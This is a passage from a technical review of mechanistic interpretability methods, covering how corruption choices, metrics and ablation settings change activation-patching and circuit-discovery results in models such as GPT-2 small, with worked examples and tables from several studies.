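The detections in the table miss at least two of the three name movers because of the corruption, not the metric. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names and left the second "John" in place, they detected all three name movers and both negative ones using the logit difference, but no S-inhibition heads. Changing the second "John" traces how the model determines which name to output, while changing the first two names traces where it processes the names themselves, so a researcher who tried only one of these corruptions would miss part of the mechanism.

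The position of the patch also matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses patching to test whether Qwen3 models plan a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet. The corruption changes the last word of the first line, for example from "bliss" to "joy". Patching that word had a clear effect in models with at least 4 billion parameters, with a peak of 0.48 at 4 billion and 0.74 at 32 billion. Patching the line break after it had no effect distinguishable from noise at any size. The estimates come from five prompt pairs, and the 95% interval for the 0.48 peak runs from 0.25 to 0.72.

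Some recent studies routinely use several corruptions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count letters, corrupts the prompt "The number of a's in apple is" by changing the word, the letter, or both.

Swaps aren't always possible. Patching copies an activation to the same position in another prompt, so both prompts need the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) had to exclude two of its corruptions from patching because they added or removed tokens. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible and noise where no matching token exists. Noise is still used on larger models. For example, *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) adds it at three standard deviations to the embeddings of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that whether noise works depends heavily on its level.

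### Locating facts in GPT-2 XL

When Meng and colleagues patched GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the effects were largest in the early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They concluded that the model recalls facts there. They used noise to corrupt the prompt, measured effects as changes in probability, and restored several neighbouring layers at once.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of facts, each with two prompts of equal length and different answers. With noise and a window of five layers, they found the same clear peak around layer 16, but it nearly disappeared when they swapped the subjects instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps, whichever metric they used.

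The metric changed which tokens looked important. The researchers summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided them by the sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject. With swaps, this ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77. A ratio below one means the middle tokens had the larger total effect, so with noise, switching from probability to the logit difference reversed the ranking.

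Restoring a window of neighbouring layers together made the peak sharper. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer alone and adding up the effects across the window. Under the original settings, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as this sum for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. Single layers had only a weak peak. A joint patch may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or several layers may produce the answer together when none can do so alone. In either case, the result describes the whole window rather than its centre layer, so Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first.

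Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results with noise are illusory or overly inflated, and they call their evidence that noise disrupts the model tentative. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the pattern reversed, and swaps produced peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. Their data show that where patching locates factual recall depends on the method, but they don't show which method is right.

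### Why the metrics disagree

Suppose that a model chooses between only two tokens, with a logit difference of 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Softmax turns these differences into probabilities for the right token of 0.982 and 0.5. A patch from the corrupted run then lowers the clean logit difference from 4 to 2, which gives a probability of 0.881. The two metrics score this patch as follows:

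effect by logit difference = (4 − 2) / (4 − 0) = 50%

effect by probability = (0.982 − 0.881) / (0.982 − 0.5) = 21%

The patch removes half of the evidence for the right token, but the probability hardly falls because it was close to its ceiling, an effect called saturation. In the other direction, a patch that raises the corrupted logit difference from 0 to 2 restores 50% by logit difference and 79% by probability. The same two-logit change therefore makes up 21% or 79% of the probability gap between the clean and corrupted runs, depending on where it starts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider logits the more natural unit because each component adds its output to the residual stream.

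Measuring probability can also hide components that push against the right answer. After the name swap, GPT-2 small gave the original right name a probability of 0.03. A patch can't lower a probability below zero, so the most negative effect possible was −0.03. The threshold for detection was −0.027, and one of the two negative name movers fell short with an effect of −0.022. Corrupting the prompt with noise instead left the probability at 0.13, which gave both heads room to show an effect. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and this metric found neither head, though the logit difference could still detect them.

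Dividing by a small probability causes the opposite problem. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J scored patches partly by the gain in probability divided by the corrupted run's probability. If a patch raises the probability by 0.05, this score is 0.5 when the corrupted run starts at 0.1 and 50 when it starts at 0.001. The study found a very pronounced peak when it swapped numbers, which Zhang and Nanda traced to such small denominators.

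The logit difference also has a weakness. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either name, making the logit difference 0. If the difference was 3.5 on the clean run and −3.5 on the corrupted run, the normalized effect is 50%, the same as for a head that restores half of the right information. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run.

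### Restoring and corrupting

Zhang and Nanda only used denoising, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, inserting corrupted activations into the clean run. Neither term implies Gaussian noise. Denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient for the model's behavior, and noising tests whether they are necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical circuit, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", to show how noising and denoising differ when a model needs several components at once. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because corrupting any of them stops the model from producing "Prize". Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring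 the head alone doesn't help, because the neuron still receives a corrupted version of "Peace". Restoring the neuron is enough, because its saved activation contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, and a researcher who took it for the whole circuit would leave out the head.

The backup heads that compensate for an ablated head come close to the opposite arrangement, in which either of two components is enough. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study found that backup heads make up for about 70% of the loss. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference would then seem to contribute only 0.6 when noised. Denoising doesn't reveal the backup head either, because it was mostly idle in the clean run and restoring its activation from that run adds little. To find it, a researcher has to noise both heads together.

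Redundancy may also explain why the same patching method gives very different results in different models. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examines cases where a change that preserves a prompt's meaning disrupts the model's reasoning. Patching recovered 43 of 60 cases in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper attributes the difference to errors passing through a bottleneck in Llama but spreading along redundant pathways in the other two models, where patching one pathway leaves the others corrupted.

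The zero for Qwen may have a simpler cause, a faulty patch. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) checks five models with an identity patch, which overwrites an activation with its own value and so shouldn't change anything. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B failed, and their patching results were weak or unstable. The failure may be specific to one implementation, but the check takes only one extra run and could distinguish a redundant model from a faulty patch.

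### Patching a direction instead of a component

A researcher may want to patch only the direction that represents a feature, not a whole head or MLP. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction whose value, when copied from another prompt, changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can be an illusion even when it succeeds.

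Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first hidden value has no influence on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would influence the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two values, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for x = 5, as if the direction stored the input, although the network never uses this route. The disconnected value differs between the two runs, and the patch moves part of that difference into the dormant value.

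Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find two directions that represent which of the two names comes first in an IOI prompt. One was in the MLP in layer 8, which plays almost no part in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. They measured the percentage decrease in the logit difference. A decrease of more than 100% means that the model on average switches to the wrong name. For the residual stream, they counted whatever the name movers don't read as disconnected.

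| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Answers flipped by the learned direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. They found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

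Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. One of their objections is that faithful directions also fail the test. In the toy network, the third hidden value is the faithful one, and patching it from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5. When they removed its disconnected part and patched along the remainder, the output was only 1.8.

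The remainder from that calculation, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has length 0.45, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length one. Rescaling the remainder to length one gives an output of 5, so the faithful direction passes the test. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction of its hidden layer. The test therefore can't distinguish the faithful direction from the illusory one in this network. GPT-2's MLP layers have 768 output dimensions, so this objection doesn't directly apply to them.

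A second objection concerns the metric. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that consistently removes about half of the logit difference matters even if it flips no answers alone. Neither group disputes the size of the effect, since Wu and colleagues reproduced flip rates of about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream.

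Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for factual recall, where they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained on. This objection weakens the evidence on factual recall but not the IOI result, which Makelov and colleagues tested on sentences with new names and templates.

Moving beyond the toy network, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that DAS, SAE reconstructions and patches along an average difference all move activations away from their natural distribution. This can happen even when a patch combines two natural activations. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the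 circle. Grant and colleagues stress that such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway.

To test patching against known answers, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers could switch them off and see which patches had depended on them. When DAS was trained on a model whose planted pathways produced unusual activity in single neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes on a task with "he" and "she" came mainly through those pathways. On that task, the distance from a patched activation to its nearest natural neighbours identified the misleading successes less well than chance.

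Their detector limits later neurons to the range of activity they show in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on activity outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when DAS was trained without access to the main directions of variation, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement at the last token depended on such activity. The low rates in the smaller models are evidence that the illusion is uncommon there, but the detector was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

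## The ablation method behind a circuit's faithfulness score

Researchers usually test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. This involves the same choices of corruption and metric as single-component patching, and several more. In one such test, the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) kept this circuit fixed and changed only the test. In some versions, the circuit scored well above 100%.

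### Six choices in one test

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices. The last column of the table shows what Wang and colleagues chose.

| Choice | Options | IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, SAE latents | Attention heads |
| Component | A unit's whole output (a node), one connection between two units (an edge), or a full path from input to output | Nodes |
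| Value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt (resampling) | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run | Corrupt a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

Every later component can read a head's output from the residual stream. Ablating the head as a node therefore changes what all of them receive, while ablating one edge changes what only one of them receives.

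An ablation can corrupt activations in a clean run or restore them in a corrupted run, and it can target either the circuit or the rest of the model, which gives four tests. Corrupting the circuit should destroy the behaviour, while corrupting the rest should leave it intact. Restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, while restoring the rest should not. Corrupting the rest and restoring the circuit both check whether the circuit matches the full model, but restoring is more lenient because the restored activations can also pass clean information along connections outside the circuit.

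Miller and colleagues compared seven influential papers on circuits and related localization work, published between 2020 and 2023, and found that no two used the same combination of ablation choices. Six took replacement values from another prompt, and the seventh, by Wang and colleagues, used a mean. Four ablated everything outside the circuit, while the other three inserted clean values into it. A faithfulness of 87% in one of these papers therefore can't be compared directly with 87% in another.

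### The IOI circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating nodes, which left each included head connected to every later component. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, the score rose substantially. With the specified token positions, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because this version of the test matches the original hypothesis most closely. The score may be higher because ablating connections removes more of those that push against the right answer, but they did not trace the cause.

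Ablating with the value from a single prompt instead of the mean lowered the score. The difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, also consistently lowered the score.

The overall score also depends on the proportion of test prompts that use each of two name orders. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the repeated name comes first. This order is called BABA, where A is the answer and B is the repeated name. In the ABBA order, the sentence begins "When Mary and John". The circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts.

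The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had averaged over about seven prompts per sentence template. A resampled value amounts to a mean over one prompt, which would explain why resampling gave lower scores. An average over a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names, which may interfere with the later heads. Averaging over more prompts dilutes these traces.

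The effect of a change to the test can vary between circuits. Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison on a circuit that completes Python docstrings in a four-layer model. Distinguishing token positions gave that circuit low scores, which suggests that much of its computation happens at positions its description leaves out.

### Averaging over prompts

Even after fixing the ablation, a researcher has to combine the results from many prompts. Suppose there are two prompts, with these logit differences:

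| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2.25/2.25, or 100%. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 187.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they averaged the ratios.

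Neither number describes this circuit well. Its logit difference is off by 1 on both prompts, or 44% of the model's average, but the errors have opposite signs and cancel in the ratio of averages. The average of ratios gives too much weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers the right name. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt's ratio is 20,000%.

Miller and colleagues found outliers of this size, in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points. The IOI circuit therefore reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, since a circuit that explains the behaviour should score similarly across the task's prompts.

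### A model with a known program

Nobody knows the correct circuit in GPT-2, so a change in the score can't show which test is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One program reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

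In the compiled model, one edge runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The input vector at each position contains the letter and its position, but the head uses only the position. Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

- Under zero ablation, the head no longer receives the position, the output changes, and the edge counts as necessary.
- Resampling takes the vector from the same position in another sequence, such as "z, w, w, y, x". The letter may change, but the position doesn't. The output stays the same, and the edge counts as unnecessary.

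Conmy and colleagues, who introduced an automated search for circuits in 2023, had used this model to compare three search algorithms. They defined the true circuit as the edges required under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched with resampling or an approximation of it. None recovered the true circuit completely. When Miller and colleagues instead defined the true circuit as the edges required under resampling, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. The same happened with a second program that reverses a sequence.

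Miller and colleagues had also modified two of the algorithms to ablate edges instead of nodes, so the improvement over the original results has two causes. But they compared the modified algorithms with both versions of the ground-truth circuit, and only the version based on resampling gave a perfect match. The earlier failure therefore came at least partly from a mismatch between two definitions of the circuit. Tracr models are tiny and have no redundant parts, so recovering their circuits perfectly doesn't mean the algorithms would do as well on a trained language model.

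### Errors and different questions

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the researcher also specifies the ablation. They suggest zero ablation for finding the parts of GPT-2 that determine whether it outputs a name at all. They suggest mean ablation for finding the parts that determine which of the names it outputs, once it is going to output one, because the mean preserves the information that a name comes next. The two methods can give different results that are both correct, because they address different questions.

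This reasoning doesn't apply to all six choices. If a paper claims that a circuit consists of particular edges at particular positions, a test that ignores the edges or the positions tests a different claim. Miller and colleagues say the test should match the circuit's description in both respects. The published IOI and docstring tests did not, because both circuits specify edges but the researchers ablated nodes.

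Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much such a mismatch can matter. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must predict "D". Their edge-level test keeps only the connections that the search selected. Their source-level test, which they say resembles what most circuit studies do, keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. For example, if a circuit has 10 selected connections from 5 heads, and each head feeds 200 later inputs, the source-level test keeps 1,000 connections. The source-level test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

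Ablating nodes, the coarser test, gave the IOI circuit the lower score, so it isn't always the more lenient choice. The scores also differ in kind, because the circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's when the test removes connections that lower it.

The number of prompts used to compute a mean affects its precision, and a researcher can increase it until the score stops changing. The order of averaging changes how the same data are summarized, and reporting the spread across prompts removes most of the ambiguity.

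The replacement value is harder to classify. Zero and mean ablation measure different things, but zero ablation may also put a trained network into a state it never encounters in normal use. A low score under zero ablation could mean either that the circuit lacks the components that lead the model to output a name, or that the zeros disrupted the heads in the circuit.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these two effects. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, which is what a researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it in a state that it never met in training. To limit spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that harms the model least:

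a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's prompts

M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the KL divergence between the two. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent.

Suppose a component outputs 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest, and the model squares this output to get its answer, which is always 4. The mean output is 0, so both mean and zero ablation change the answer to 0 and make the component look essential. Replacing the output with the constant 2 keeps every answer at 4, so the loss under optimal ablation is zero. This is reasonable because only the output's sign varies, and the model doesn't use the sign.

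Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower average loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over constants, and the best constant does at least as well as that average. On the IOI task, the median attention head or MLP had an optimal ablation loss that was 11.1% of its zero ablation loss, 17.7% of its resampling loss and 33.0% of its mean ablation loss.

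Li and Janson also searched separately under each ablation for IOI circuits of 400 to 500 edges and compared them with random circuits of similar size. The table shows the KL divergence from the full model.

| Replacement value | Random circuits | Best circuit found |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over IOI prompts | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| Value from an unrelated IOI prompt | 6.527 | 1.779 |
| Value from the same sentence with other names | 4.264 | 0.191 |
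| Optimal constant | 2.723 | 0.176 |

Li and Janson call the second row resampling and the third row counterfactual ablation, whereas Miller and colleagues use "resampling" for a test that resembles the third row. The best circuit's loss is about nine times as high in the second row as in the third, so a paper that says only that it used "resampling" leaves out important information. One objection to optimal ablation is that the fitted constants could produce the behaviour by themselves, and the random circuits test this. The constants lowered the loss of random circuits, but not to anywhere near that of the best circuit.

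Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is also the fairer test because it agrees better with the circuit found by careful manual work on the IOI task. Under the other ablations, their search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual circuit and 84% to 85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the manual one. This supports optimal ablation only if the manual circuit is close to correct, and a faithfulness test should help establish whether it is.

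Optimal ablation also depends on the choice of task. Li and Janson fit the constants to IOI prompts, so a constant can carry anything these prompts have in common, including the fact that a name comes next. It can't easily carry position, because they use the same constant at every token. In the Tracr model, it would therefore remove the positional information that resampling preserves. Li and Janson count the loss of shared information as distortion, while Miller and colleagues treat it as a sign that the test covers a larger task. A constant that already supplies the decision to output a name keeps a researcher from seeing how GPT-2 makes that decision.

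### A shared benchmark

If the test partly defines the task, one remedy is for everyone to use the same test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for this purpose, covering IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt, and the evaluation replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the counterfactual. Mueller and colleagues agree that this pairing largely defines the task. For instance, if the counterfactual prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random name.

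Their faithfulness formula has the same form as the normalized effect of a patch, with m as the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the counterfactual one:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

The empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit −3.5. Then f is (3 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5), or 93%. Wang and colleagues would divide 3 by 3.5 and get 86%.

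Subtracting the empty circuit's score matters because that score depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling activations from an athlete in another sport gave 0%, because those activations pointed to the wrong sport. An accuracy of 33% would therefore mean that the circuit contributes nothing under mean ablation but something under resampling.

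MIB evaluates a series of circuits, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and reports two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits have an f of 1.5 at every size gets a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, while a method whose circuits always have an f of 1 gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The first method has the better CPR because its circuits push harder towards the right answer, and the second has the better CMD because its circuits behave like the model.

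The table compares three versions of edge attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge. The versions differ only in the ablation used to find the circuits, and the evaluation always uses counterfactual values. The last column gives each version's AUROC for telling true edges from false ones in a separate model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known IOI circuit. The CPR values come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB.

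| Ablation used in the search | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual ablation does far better than the others on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the search and the evaluation then use the same ablation. The Tracr algorithms also did well once their search and evaluation matched in this way. On Qwen-2.5, the CMD scores are nearly equal and the CPR ranking reverses. On the known circuit, counterfactual ablation does slightly worse than the others. A high score on MIB's test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method has found the true edges.

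A standard test has removed some of the variation in scores, because methods on the same MIB leaderboard are evaluated with the same ablation and circuit sizes. It doesn't show whether their ranking would hold under another ablation, and results still vary between models. One competition entry, which scores whole paths through the model instead of single edges, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small's IOI task, among the best results, but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, where random circuits scored 0.72. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, too few to show whether researchers are converging on a common test.

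## Circuit discovery when data and settings are varied together

Wang and colleagues assembled the IOI circuit by hand. Automatic methods now search for circuits, which requires the six ablation choices from the previous section and new ones, such as which prompts to average over and how many connections to keep. Two researchers studying the same behaviour would probably differ in several of these choices at once. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the resulting circuits would overlap.

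### From edges to a circuit

An automatic search starts from the graph of all a model's edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each attention head is treated as having three separate inputs (query, key and value). Every layer has 12 heads and one MLP, so a head in layer b, counting from 0, can read the token embeddings and the outputs of 13b earlier components. The layer's 12 heads therefore have 36(1 + 13b) incoming edges. Its MLP reads the same sources plus those 12 heads, and the final output reads all 157 sources. Over 12 layers, this gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output.

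The search first scores every edge on every prompt. If m is the metric, such as the logit difference, and x is a clean prompt, the exact score of edge e is:

S(e, x) = m(x with e set to its value from the corrupted prompt) − m(x)

If patching an edge lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.1, its score on that prompt is −0.4. The search then averages each edge's scores over all the prompts. It keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero and drops any that are no longer on a path from the input to the output. The researcher decides how many edges to keep.

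Exact scoring takes two runs of the model for every edge and prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' automated search, goes through the graph and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold, instead of scoring every edge separately. It still needs a run for each candidate edge, and each removal affects the measurement of the next edge.

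### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the scores of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how fast the metric changes when an edge's activation a changes slightly. EAP multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations:

EAP score = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

The EAP estimate is accurate only if the metric changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose an edge carries the number 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the metric equals this number but is capped at 2. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 2 to 1, so the exact score is −1. But the metric is flat at 3, so its gradient there is zero. EAP therefore gives the edge a score of 0, and the search may discard it.

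EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the example, the gradient is 0 at a = 3 and a = 2.5, and 1 at a = 1.5 and a = 1. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by −2 gives the exact score of −1.

EAP-IG weights every point on the path equally, even if the activation changes much more in some parts than in others. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and from 3 to 4 in the second half, where the gradient is 5. The metric rises by 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of 3 and gets 12. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose CEAP, which weights each gradient by the activation change in that part of the path and gets 8. They prove that when a metric is a sum of separate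 branches, CEAP ranks the branches by their true effects, while EAP-IG can rank them wrongly.

Estimation errors can leave an important component out of a circuit. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), one attention head ranks 7th on the IOI task by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The other 19 heads in the top 20 by exact patching are also in the top 20 by attribution patching.

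### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and measure its variance. They computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small on the IOI task and on the "greater-than" task of completing a year. They then divided the standard deviation of each edge's scores across prompts by the size of its mean:

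CV = σ / |μ|

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was often close to 0.5 for exact scores and often above 1 for EAP. With exact scores, an edge that changes the logit difference by 0.2 on average would therefore often have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and EAP would add its own error.

Averaging edge scores over prompts removes much of their variation. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, so a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5 leaves an uncertainty of about 5%, and a CV of 1 leaves about 10%. But even small errors can change which edges are kept in the circuit. If the cut-off is 20 edges and the 20th has an average score of 0.100 while the 21st has 0.098, an error of 5% can swap them. Many edges may lie that close to the cut-off.

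### New samples and new wording

To measure the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts. Each is a random sample with replacement, so some prompts can repeat and others can be left out. They ran the whole EAP-IG search on each dataset and compared every pair of resulting circuits. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. Besides IOI and greater-than, they tested subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose the verb form that fits a noun. The table shows the mean Jaccard index for each combination of model and task.

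| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
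| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The averages in the last row cover different sets of tasks. For the five combinations with all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement also means little, because EAP-IG's circuit for that task had only one edge.

Surprisingly, bootstrap resampling of the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing the prompts did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. However, the bootstrap circuits also reproduced the full model's behaviour less well. On IOI, those for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for new datasets and 16% for paraphrases. Low overlap between a search's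 circuits is weak evidence about how the model produces a behaviour if most of those circuits fail to reproduce it.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, describes circuits from EAP and its variants as highly stable across data resamples. This contradicts the Llama results in the table, but overlap between bootstrap circuits ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 across models and tasks, so both may be right for different models and tasks.

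A better estimator can reduce the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each. Across samples, circuits from CEAP overlapped as much as or more than those from EAP-IG, and were about equally faithful. They compared the methods separately for each sentence template because they had found that different templates activate different circuits.

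Wu, Tonin and Cevher computed a circuit for each of 1,000 individual prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Noise alone would not sort the prompts by template. A circuit averaged over both groups may combine two mechanisms and describe neither well. This doesn't contradict the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases, which comes from circuits averaged over many prompts on the other two tasks. Wu et al. doubt that researchers can find one circuit that covers a whole task, since a task can be worded in countless ways.

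### Changing the settings of the search

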